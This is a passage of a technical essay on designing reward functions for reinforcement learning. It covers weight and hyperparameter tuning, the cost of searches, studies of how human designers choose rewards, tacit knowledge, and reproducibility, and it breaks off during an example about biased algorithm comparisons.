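A reward weight is a hyperparameter, since the designer fixes it before training and training doesn't correct it. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) explicitly treats λ, the single weight on its heuristic reward, as a hyperparameter. It adds the weighted reward to the task reward and retrains with different values of λ on three simulated robot tasks. In *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attempts to automate such choices, Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022) warn that even small changes in hyperparameters can significantly affect performance and stability.

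The weights trade off against each other, so a designer cannot tune them one at a time. Suppose a robot that walks as commanded earns 1 point per step for its speed. It loses 0.25 to the torque penalty, 0.25 to the acceleration penalty and 0.2 to the rest, so its net reward is 0.3. A robot that stands still earns about 0.02 for its speed and loses nothing. Doubling either the torque weight or the acceleration weight cuts the reward for walking to 0.05, which still beats standing, so a designer who tested the two changes separately would judge each one safe. But doubling both cuts the reward to −0.2, and the best policy is then to stand still unless the robot can find a gentler gait.

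Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so only the ratios between weights determine which policy is best. The overall scale can still affect learning. SAC, for instance, adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, and larger rewards make this bonus relatively smaller. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues tested the effect of scale in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), using Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's median score for distance travelled was 8,199 when their search adjusted the overall scale separately from the weights, and 7,625 when it adjusted only the weights, over a correspondingly wider range. On a simulated humanoid, the difference was not statistically significant.

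The discount factor also interacts with the weights, because it changes the balance between immediate penalties and later rewards. Suppose a robot arm needs 100 steps to press a button, each step incurs an effort penalty of 0.01 points, and a successful press earns a bonus on the last step. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds about 1.7 points. With 0.97, the bonus has to exceed about 6.5 points. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) found that 0.97 worked better for walking and 0.99 for copying recorded human movements.

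The evidence on the learning rate is more mixed. *MetaForge* (2026) trained a language-model agent to use software tools, with a separate reward for correctly formatted calls, and tested a grid of learning rates and format-reward sizes. One learning rate was best or nearly best for every reward size, and one reward size was best for every learning rate, so tuning them separately would have worked. But the reward size mattered little at low learning rates and much more at high ones, where a large format reward compounded the loss of accuracy.

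### The size of a full search

The surest way to catch such interactions is to test every combination. The cost is

total cost = candidates × seeds × cost per run

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses a simplified driving task whose reward is a weighted sum of six features. Testing every combination of three values per weight would mean trying 729 candidate rewards (3⁶), and training with five random seeds for each would take 3,645 runs. Yang and colleagues needed about four hours per run on a laptop with one graphics processor. At that speed, doing the runs one after another would take 14,580 hours, or about 20 months.

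A full grid over all 14 weights of the walking reward would have 4.8 million candidates. Changing one weight at a time would need only 13 candidates and 65 runs, which would take 11 days, but it could miss the combination that makes the robot stand still.

Tuning may continue after the first good set of weights. He and Dragan describe reward design as a cycle in which an engineer chooses weights that work in some traffic situations, later finds one where they fail, and revises them to work there too. Their method shortens this cycle by proposing situations in which the current reward is likely to fail.

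### Telling two rewards apart

Because runs that differ only in their seed can end very differently, a designer who trains one policy with each of two rewards may be comparing luck. How many seeds a fair comparison needs depends on the difference between the two average results, divided by the standard deviation between seeds. If this ratio is d, the approximate number of seeds per reward is

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

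This assumes a two-sided t-test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power. Such a test wrongly finds a difference between two equally good rewards 5 per cent of the time and detects a real difference of the assumed size 80 per cent of the time.

Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The designer then needs about 16 seeds per reward to tell one that gives 80 per cent success from one that gives 90, and about 64 to tell 80 from 85 per cent. Testing the grid of 729 candidates with 16 seeds each raises the total from 3,645 runs to 11,664, which would take 5 years on the laptop. With 64 seeds each, the total is 46,656 runs, which would take 21 years.

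Researchers usually do far fewer runs. *FastTD3* averages its results over three, and *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of simulated robot tasks, uses five. With five runs, the test detects a difference of one standard deviation less than a third of the time, and it reliably detects only differences of about two standard deviations or more.

A large search also inflates the winning reward's score, because the winner is selected partly by luck. If all 729 rewards were equally good, the best average over five seeds would still be about 1.4 standard deviations above the true value. Training the winner again with new seeds and using only the new results corrects this.

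A designer can avoid many of these runs by using a few seeds to discard the worst candidates and saving the larger numbers of seeds for the best ones. For example, rejecting a reward that leaves the robot lying on its back doesn't require a statistical test. This approach helps most when the good rewards clearly outperform the bad ones.

### Stopping runs early

A designer can also reduce training by stopping unpromising runs early. Suppose they train 27 candidate rewards for a ninth of the full length, then the best nine for a third, and then the best three for the full length. Even if each stage starts from scratch, this takes as much training as nine full runs instead of 27.

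Stopping training runs early can rule out a reward that produces slow learning but a good final result. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated human arm to press the correct one of four buttons. Training converged after 12 million steps with a bonus of 8 for each press, after 17 million with 50, and after 24 million with 100. A search that stopped at 15 million steps would have rejected the two larger bonuses, even though they did not lower the final success rate. That mistake would have been harmless here, because a bonus of 8 worked just as well. It matters when the slower candidate ends up ahead, as happened with some of the settings that Khatri and colleagues tested on language models.

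Early results are especially hard to judge when the reward changes during training. Seo and colleagues start with small penalties and raise them as the robot learns to stay upright for longer. A policy's early score comes from an easier reward than the final one, so a candidate reward with harsh final penalties may look no worse than the others until late in the run.

### Tuning weights and hyperparameters together

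Dierkes and colleagues studied how far an automatic search can reduce the training needed. They first directly measured how hyperparameters and reward weights interact in LunarLander, a simple simulation of a spacecraft landing. For each pair of one hyperparameter and one reward weight, they tested every combination of 100 values of each with ten seeds, for a total of 100,000 short runs per pair.

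The best reward weight for approaching the landing pad depended strongly on the discount factor. The best weight on speed depended less on the hyperparameters, and the best weight on tilting hardly depended on them at all. The best learning rate was almost the same for all reward weights. The region of good settings for the approach weight had an irregular shape and sharp edges, so a setting halfway between two good ones could fail.

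Dierkes and colleagues then used a search program called DEHB to choose the settings. DEHB tries many candidates in short runs and promotes the best to longer ones, as in the example above. It scored each candidate by the task metric, averaged over three seeds. They repeated each search five times and retrained every winner with ten new seeds. The table gives some of the median results. Higher is better except for LunarLander, where the score is the landing time. In Wipe, a simulated robot arm cleans a table.

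| Task and algorithm | Default settings | Weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |

Tuning the reward weights and hyperparameters together helped most on Humanoid, where neither alone gave the full improvement. On Wipe, most of the gain came from the hyperparameters. For Ant and LunarLander with PPO, tuning only the weights gave slightly worse results than the defaults. Chance may partly explain this, since the best settings were chosen using only three seeds and then retested on new ones.

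The search also used much less compute than a grid search would. With PPO on Humanoid, it covered seven hyperparameters and three reward weights. A grid with three values of each would have 59,049 combinations, but DEHB used the equivalent of 133 full training runs and finished in 36 hours on about six GPUs. In most cases, the joint search matched the best separate search after about a third of its budget, so searching more settings together added little compute.

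This result depends on some prior knowledge. Dierkes and colleagues took the terms from existing rewards and based the range for each weight on the size of its default value. They argue that designers usually have a rough idea of how important each term is. This seems reasonable for walking but less so for an unfamiliar task. They also kept the terms fixed during the search, whereas some later methods use language models to propose new ones.

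It also needs a task metric that a program can compute, because the return is not a reliable substitute. In Wipe, the default reward gives a higher return to an arm that stays in contact with a dirty table than to one that cleans it quickly. The policies from the joint search cleaned slightly more than those from the hyperparameter search but scored lower on the default reward, 127 against 134, so a designer comparing returns would have picked the policies that cleaned less.

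*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) presents a method that adjusts the weights of several rewards while a language model trains, so that a single run can cover many settings instead of testing one fixed set of weights. This removes part of the search but adds new choices, such as which of four candidate formulas to use for an additional reward in one version of the method. One run took 14 hours on average on eight H200 GPUs, so even a small search over those choices takes a lot of computing time.

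### When the exact weights matter little

Selder and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that reward weights need little tuning. They trained more than 500 policies to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles, and each policy can take 12 to 72 hours to train. The reward combines a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for distance from the target, and a penalty for effort.

Leaving out part of the reward often mattered far more than changing its weight. In the button task, the arm succeeded nearly every time when trained with both the bonus and the distance penalty, but less than 25 per cent of the time when either was missing. With only the bonus, it learned to press just one of the four buttons, and with only the distance penalty, it touched the buttons from the side without pressing them.

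The researchers then varied one weight at a time. Without an effort penalty, every bonus from 0.5 to 100 gave a success rate of 100 per cent, and changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 made hardly any difference. But when the effort weight was too high relative to the distance weight, the arm pressed only the nearest button or stopped moving. The threshold depended on the formula for effort. A penalty on squared muscle signals alone worked over the widest range of weights, while penalties that also covered changes in torque or joint acceleration failed at lower weights.

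Selder and colleagues turned these results into five guidelines, which a designer follows in order. The designer starts with a term that guides the arm towards the target, and adds a bonus for completing the task. If earning the bonus ends the attempt, the designer raises it when the arm reaches the target without finishing, and lowers it when training takes too long. If the arm can collect the bonus repeatedly, the designer keeps it small. The designer first tries the reward without an effort penalty, and adds one only if the movement is unstable, for example if the arm trembles. Finally, if the arm fails to approach the target, the designer reduces the effort weight or raises the distance weight, and does the opposite if the arm moves erratically.

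They tested this advice on two new tasks. In a typing task, a distance penalty and a bonus of 30 brought the error rate to 10 per cent or less after two million steps. An earlier method had needed five million steps and a two-stage training programme to get below 10 per cent. In the other, the arm used a joystick to park a toy car in all ten test attempts.

These results are encouraging for tasks with a visible target and a clear moment of success. But the reward had only three weights, compared with 14 for the walking robot, and a robot that can fall needs terms that the study did not test. The study varied one weight at a time around a working baseline, so it covered only some of the combinations, and many settings had three seeds or fewer. Arms with a 100 per cent success rate can also differ in quality. For example, some successful arms pressed one of the buttons with the back of the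 hand.

### Algorithms that need less tuning

If the hyperparameters could stay fixed, a designer would have only the reward to tune. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, comes close to this. It learned more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters, including Atari games, simulated robot control and Minecraft. It learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on imagined rollouts. It also rescales returns so tasks with large and small rewards can share the same settings.

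This is good evidence that a well-designed algorithm can make much hyperparameter tuning unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about reward weights, because most of those tasks came from benchmarks that already had a reward. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research relies on such benchmarks, whereas in a practical application the choice of reward can determine whether a project succeeds.

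Sabatini and colleagues provide more direct evidence for robots. They took rewards others had designed for PPO and used them unchanged with an improved version of SAC. This version matched PPO on five four-legged robots with one set of hyperparameters and did better on two humanoids, for which they changed one exploration setting. But its results varied more between seeds, and on one humanoid a high return did not always mean natural movement. The researchers suggest that this humanoid's reward may need revising. *FastTD3* also reports that a reward tuned for one algorithm can suit another badly.

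### Fast simulation and short rewards

Making each run faster may be the most effective way to shorten the search for a reward. On a single A100 graphics processor, *MuJoCo Playground* trains manipulation policies at about 76,000 to 140,000 simulated steps per second. A better algorithm can reduce training time further. On HumanoidBench, a set of difficult humanoid tasks, leading algorithms, including DreamerV3, failed to solve many of the tasks in 48 hours, while FastTD3 solved a range of them in under three hours.

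Seo and colleagues trained two humanoid robots to walk in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics processor, in a simulation with rough ground and random pushes. They used fewer than ten reward terms instead of the usual 20 or more, adding a term only when the robot needed it. Almost the same list worked for both robots and for three algorithms.

Sabatini and colleagues nevertheless criticise this line of work for relying on engineered, task-specific rewards and many sensitive hyperparameters. Both descriptions may be fair. A short list is easier to tune, but the 15 minutes do not include the work of finding it. Seo and colleagues report that an earlier version of one of their algorithms was unstable until they tuned it carefully.

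The next table shows how long the search over 729 candidates would take at different times per run, if one machine did all the runs one after another. The times per run come from Seo, Yang and Selder and their colleagues, and from the language-model experiments on dynamic reward weighting.

| Task | One run | 5 seeds per candidate | 16 seeds per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 15 minutes, one GPU | 38 days | 4 months |
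| Four-legged walking | 4 hours, one laptop GPU | 1.7 years | 5.3 years |
| Arm with muscles | 12 to 72 hours | 5 to 30 years | 16 to 96 years |
| Language model, mathematics | 14 hours, eight GPUs | 5.8 years | 19 years |

For walking robots, a small laboratory can now run a search that once needed a computing cluster, especially if it uses a method like DEHB instead of a grid. According to *mjlab* (2026), even students new to reinforcement learning used its fast simulation framework to train their first walking policies in a course at Berkeley.

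The savings are smaller for other tasks. Seo and colleagues used four larger processors to train a humanoid to copy whole-body movements such as dancing. Fast physics simulation helps less with the simulated arm, because it has to control its muscles using camera images and touch, and with a language model, because it has to generate long answers. A policy that walks in simulation can also fail on the real robot, and the designer then has to correct the simulation and train again.

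As runs become cheaper, the designer's time accounts for a larger share of the cost. A program can measure whether a robot keeps to its commanded speed, but someone usually has to watch the robot to judge whether it walks naturally. Watching one minute of video from each of 3,645 policies would take about 61 hours.

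## How experts design rewards and what they leave unwritten

Few designers can test 729 candidate rewards, so most rely on judgement to choose the handful they test. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) is the main direct study of that judgement. It first surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error, and the rewards in every publication covered by an earlier survey of autonomous-driving research had been refined the same way. Fifteen practitioners had started from a reward that someone else had written. To judge their rewards, 18 watched the finished policy and 15 plotted a performance measure, but only two scored example rollouts.

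### A reward made of four numbers

The researchers ran their experiments in Hungry Thirsty, a variant of the grid world in which Singh and colleagues had searched for optimal rewards. As in the original, the task metric is the number of steps on which the simulated animal is not hungry, and the animal cannot eat while thirsty. Each rollout lasts 200 steps, walls block some routes, and the animal becomes thirsty again with a probability of 10 per cent at each step.

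As before, a reward consists of four numbers:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The task metric written this way is [0, 0, 1, 1]. It is sparse, but every algorithm in the study could learn from it, so a designer could solve the task by copying the metric into the reward.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Designers usually tune a reward with one algorithm and one set of hyperparameters. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfit* if it beats an alternative in the setting where the designer tuned it but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of settings. They borrowed the term from supervised learning, where an overfit model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

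To find out how common this is, they gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. Dropping combinations that obviously favour staying at the water left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each reward for 2,000 rollouts and repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates, for about 52,000 runs per setting. They ranked the rewards by the total steps the animal spent fed during training and compared the rankings between settings.

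They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. They also compared four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards: Q-learning, PPO, A2C (an on-policy method related to PPO), and DDQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning).

| Settings compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
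|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 | 46% to 50% |

Using one setting to predict which of two rewards would work better in another was therefore little more accurate than guessing. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is an extreme case. Over 1,000 new runs, the animal was fed for about 47 steps per rollout with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about six with 0.99. This is probably because a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to −5 with the lower discount factor and −100 with the higher one. If the learner's predictions start at zero, they must fall much further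 in the second case, and until they do, untried actions look better than familiar ones.

Chance accounts for some of the disagreement, since each score is an average over only ten runs. In the first test of [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the animal was fed for 46 steps per rollout with DDQN and almost never with A2C. In 30 new runs, the gap was smaller but still large, at about 28 steps with DDQN and 3 with A2C. The scores also combine how fast the animal learns with how well it finally behaves, so two rewards could rank differently and still produce equally good final policies.

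The reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] performed best at a discount factor of 0.99. In follow-up tests of 1,000 runs each, it also did at least as well as the rewards that had seemed best at 0.8 and 0.5, though it fell behind at the higher learning rate. This reward is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 at every step. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the unaltered task metric. Staying close to the metric may therefore protect against overfitting, at least when the metric is easy enough to learn from.

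The neural-network algorithms took three to nine minutes per run. Testing all 5,196 rewards with them, ten runs each, would have taken about 22 months on the researchers' machine, so they used 107 rewards that people had written in the second part of the study.

### Thirty designers at work

The 30 participants, from four US research universities, were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, thinking aloud while a researcher took notes. They could watch the trained animal and see graphs of the task metric, the return and the squares it visited. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus. After 12 participants had struggled with a grid of 36 squares, the researchers gave the other 18 a grid of 16.

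Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97 per cent shaped the reward although they had no need to. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward without training an agent, so randomness in training could not affect the results. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards produced behaviour as good as the task metric would have, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53 per cent) had submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in some layouts, although the instructions explained that the layout would vary.

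The researchers looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. For 15 participants, a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. Participant P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept the animal fed for about 28 steps per rollout with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept it fed for 0.2 steps. The much larger numbers may have caused the drop.

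Fifteen out of 22 is probably an overestimate. A discarded reward had to win by only four fed steps per rollout, and someone with three discarded rewards had nine chances to meet that threshold, three for each algorithm. The test also ignored the algorithm settings the participant had chosen. When the researchers instead averaged each reward's results over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46 per cent) had discarded a clearly better reward.

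### Scoring states and forgetting that rewards add up

The most common cause of invalid rewards was choosing numbers by ranking how good it is to be in each state, which 25 of the 30 participants did. P25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty, and so chose the rewards [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

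Each number looks sensible by itself, but the learner maximises their sum. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid. The animal earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps out. It then eats for about ten steps at 1 point each before thirst returns, and loses 1 point on each of the nine steps back:

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 points in 28 steps

That is about 0.13 points a step, while an animal that never leaves the water earns about 0.3. The best policy is therefore to keep drinking and never eat, which scores zero on the task metric.

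Only nine participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the animal collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward listed for P23, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], gives half a point per step for being in that state. This reward still works when the food is close, because a trip to food three steps away earns about 0.7 points a step, more than the 0.5 for staying at the water. It fails when the food is far away, because a nine-step trip earns almost exactly 0.5 points a step, and thirst cuts some trips short, which brings the average below 0.5.

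P23's rule is also not quite right. Every rollout lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.3 from each of P25's four numbers lowers every policy's total by the same amount. The new reward, [−1.3, 0, −0.65, 0.7], gives zero reward for waiting at the water, but the best policy is still to wait there. In this task, only the differences between the numbers affect which policy is best.

### Three kinds of unwritten know-how

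A list of four numbers contains none of this reasoning. If designers know things that their reward functions leave out, other people may be unable to repeat or improve on their work. Philosophers and sociologists discuss this problem as *tacit knowledge*. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep their balance without knowing how they do it, or even with a completely wrong idea of how.

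The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists when he visited seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970 (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone. They learned through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. Twice, people failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

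In a later article, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge broadly as anything that scientists can pass on in person but cannot, or do not, set out in words, diagrams or formulas. For reward design, it helps to divide this category into narrower ones.

Some know-how, such as balancing on a bicycle or recognising a familiar face, is hard to write down. Other know-how goes unwritten only because nobody has noticed that it matters, and it can be stated in one sentence once somebody understands the reason. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that one type of laser worked only if the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode was short. People who had visited a working laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, while those who had only the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their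 lasers failed.

Other know-how would be easy to write down, but nobody reports it. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that its authors succeeded but never includes enough information for others to do the same. Some scientists truthfully answered every question visitors asked but volunteered nothing.

Finally, folklore passes from person to person in the same way as real skill, but it may be false. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the shapes had to be very precise. Another group found the shapes impossible to make. A British laboratory had filed them roughly by hand, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

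Booth and colleagues identified six strategies that their participants used: folklore, intuition, trial and error, hypothesis, random choice and reason. Reasons and hypotheses are mostly know-how that participants could state when asked but that goes unreported. P5, for instance, realised that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty was punishing the animal on its way back to the water. About half the participants explained an error of this kind before changing their reward.

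P25's remark "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important" is folklore, although P20's result suggests it has some truth. Trial and error and random choice are search methods, but they produce knowledge in the form of a list of rewards that failed or nearly worked. Designers tend to throw this list away. Some participants discarded a better reward than the one they submitted, and for them the list was more useful than the final answer.

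This leaves intuition as the only strategy that might be tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, but the transcripts don't show whether it is. When P28 gave one state "some arbitrary small value", they may have been using a practised feel for suitable numbers or just guessing.

### How much skill the experts have

A skill that nobody can describe may still be real, but it should show in the results. The physicists' skill showed in their working lasers. In another of Collins's examples, a group in Glasgow could not reproduce Russian measurements of how long sapphire crystals vibrate. The group succeeded in 1999, after exchanging visits with the Moscow team and working beside one of its members for a second week.

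About half of the reward designers failed a comparable test, which they could have passed by copying the task metric. Most of the failures came from a habit of thought that many of the designers shared. This suggests that much of what experts know about rewards is unreliable, and that newcomers who learn by working alongside them will learn their mistakes too.

But the study may have missed the skills that matter most. It covered a single toy task, and participants had one hour, whereas a designer may work on a real robot for months. Most were students, and some may have qualified as experts by passing a course. There was no group of beginners, so we can't tell how much the participants' experience helped. They also couldn't choose the reward's terms. A robotics engineer's most useful knowledge may be which terms to include, or how to tell from a poor gait what is wrong with the weights,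 and Hungry Thirsty tests neither skill. Shaping, which experts practise most, could bring little benefit because the task was already learnable without it.

Having to explain each choice aloud may also have led participants to design worse rewards than they would have in silence. Polanyi argued that people perform a skill worse when they focus on its separate parts, as a batsman misses the ball if he looks at his bat. This effect seems less likely for choosing four numbers than for hitting a ball, and it doesn't explain why so many participants made the same error.

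### A score for comparing whole rollouts

If designers go wrong by judging single states, a tool that makes them compare whole rollouts should help. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed one called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. Someone who knows the task looks at pairs of recorded rollouts and says which is better in each. A program then computes the return of every rollout under the proposed reward and counts how often the higher return goes to the preferred one. If there are no ties, the score is

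(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. This is Kendall's tau again, applied to rollouts, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

Their driving example shows a mistake that the score can reveal. A safe trip has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who arrives safely nine times out of ten and crashes once has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. Under this reward, that driver is better than a parked car. Suppose the person prefers the parked car but agrees with the rest of the order. The reward then matches the person's order on five of the six possible pairs and reverses one, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The designer can see that the penalty for crashing is too small.

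Computing the score requires recorded rollouts but no new training, so a designer can check a change to the weights in seconds. Potential-based shaping does not change the score if all the rollouts start in the same state. P25 could have compared an animal that waits at the water with one that travels back and forth, and would have seen that the wrong one scored higher.

In a first test, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. With the score, they picked rewards that produced good policies 41 per cent more often and reported a lower mental workload. 82 per cent preferred having the score.

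In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task. The participants, who all had a master's degree or doctorate, chose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land on a marked pad. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, along with one researcher's preference for each pair and the clips' returns under the current weights. Six also saw the score. The researchers then trained five policies with each final reward.

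With the score, the policies landed on the pad an average of 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent without it. Participants who had the score also reported about 30 per cent less mental workload. But the groups were very small. The published average and standard error for the five people without the score imply that one wrote a reward that nearly always worked and the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.042) only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the score cannot do harm.

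Even with the score, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. They were still using trial and error, but it took little compute. Training five policies after each of the 44 changes would have taken 220 runs per person.

Muslimani and colleagues then used a program to find the weights. The score jumps whenever a pair changes order, so a program cannot improve it by small adjustments. They replaced it with a smooth version that also limits the influence of any single pair, making it less sensitive to mistaken preferences. With rewards learned from all 148 of the researcher's preferences, the lander came down on the pad 70 per cent of the time. With the standard way of learning from preferences, it did so 50 per cent of the time, but the difference could be due to chance.

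The reward that comes with Lunar Lander succeeded every time. It was written by hand and did better than the rewards from the average participant and the learning program, which is some evidence that experts can design good rewards when they are free to train policies along the way. The preferences can also correct a reward only for behavior that appears in the clips. If no clip shows a lander hovering indefinitely to collect points, a reward that encourages hovering can still get a perfect score.

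### Deriving a reward step by step

The coefficient evaluates a reward that someone has already proposed. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) try to develop a procedure that a non-expert could follow to propose the reward itself.

The designer first lists the aims of the task and asks why each one matters, repeating the question until they reach the fundamental aims. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic and roadworks both matter because they save time. The designer then chooses a measure for each fundamental aim, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

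This usually gives too many measurements, so the next step removes the redundant ones. The designer draws a diagram of which measurements affect which others, and can leave out a measurement if the chosen ones account for everything that directly causes it. For example, if harsh braking and sharp turns were the only causes of passengers' discomfort, the designer could measure those two instead of questioning passengers. A standard algorithm finds the cheapest set of measurements that meets this condition. This step conflicts slightly with Shi and Knox's own warning against rewarding how a task is done instead of its results, because it can replace a result with its causes.

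The last step sets the weights by asking the designer to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Suppose the reward depends only on time and cost. Someone who would pay $2 to save five minutes values a minute at more than 40 cents. The next question might offer the same five minutes for $4. Each question splits the remaining range of weights roughly in half, so ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms, whereas the size of a full grid search grows exponentially.

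Shi and Knox have not yet tested the procedure on designers or trained a policy with its results. The procedure assumes that the designer knows the causes, that a weighted sum can express what people want, and that every answer is correct. Each answer permanently rules out part of the range, so a single mistake could exclude the right weights, whereas a reward learned from many preferences can tolerate some errors.

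Both methods help a designer state what they want, but neither makes the resulting reward easy to learn from. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one, treated as a hyperparameter, that helps a particular algorithm learn it. The first can be used to compare algorithms fairly. Designers have to find the second by training policies, and they may have to find it again when they change the algorithm. Selder and colleagues' guidelines for arm movements explain some of what designers need to know to write the second reward, but only for a narrow family of problems.

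## Effects on reproducibility and the pace of results

A research paper usually reports the final reward function but not the rejected versions. How much this omission matters depends on what other researchers are trying to reproduce.

An unreported reward detail doesn't affect researchers who only want to rerun the original code, as long as the released version is the one used for the paper, because the code contains that detail. The result can still change. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that fixing the seed may not remove all the randomness, since calculations on graphics processors can vary slightly from run to run.

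Researchers who reimplement a method from a paper's description have to guess whatever is missing. Suppose a paper gives a discount factor of 0.99 but not the length of a time step. At 10 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent of its value. At 50 steps a second, it counts for only 0.7 per cent and has little effect on what the program learns. The best policy may therefore be quite different even though the reward formula is the same.

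Researchers may also want to know whether a conclusion holds for another robot, task or algorithm. Even a complete reward formula may not be enough, because they need to know why each term is there and what went wrong without it. If the new experiment fails, they can't easily tell whether the conclusion was wrong or the reward suited only the original setting.

### Missing details in driving research

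In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, rule for ending a rollout and time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors.

Eight teams also explained how they designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum and adjusted its terms or weights by trial and error until they were satisfied with the policy.

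A reader who has the full details of a reward can check which behaviour it favours. Knox and colleagues could compare a parked car with a car that crashes halfway to its destination for nine of the ten papers, and seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. For the other two, they worked out how often a car could crash before parking scored higher. In the driving example used earlier, five safe trips make up for one crash. If each trip is a kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, that reward favours driving over parking as long as the car covers more than 5.5 kilometres per crash. By a rough estimate, even the most cautious published reward would favour driving over parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

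Most of the papers with shaped rewards judged their policies by other measures, so these flaws did not necessarily spoil the original results. The flaws are more likely to cause problems when someone reuses the reward, because a stronger algorithm may learn dangerous behaviour that a weaker one missed. Knox and colleagues reviewed only ten papers, chosen arbitrarily from one field, and reporting may have improved since.

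### How a tuned reward biases a comparison

Knox and colleagues also warn that a comparison tends to favour whichever algorithm the designer used while tuning the reward. To see how large this effect can be, suppose algorithms A and B each have an average success rate of 70 per cent over ten candidate rewards, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between rewards. Suppose also that the rewards that suit A are unrelated to those that suit B.

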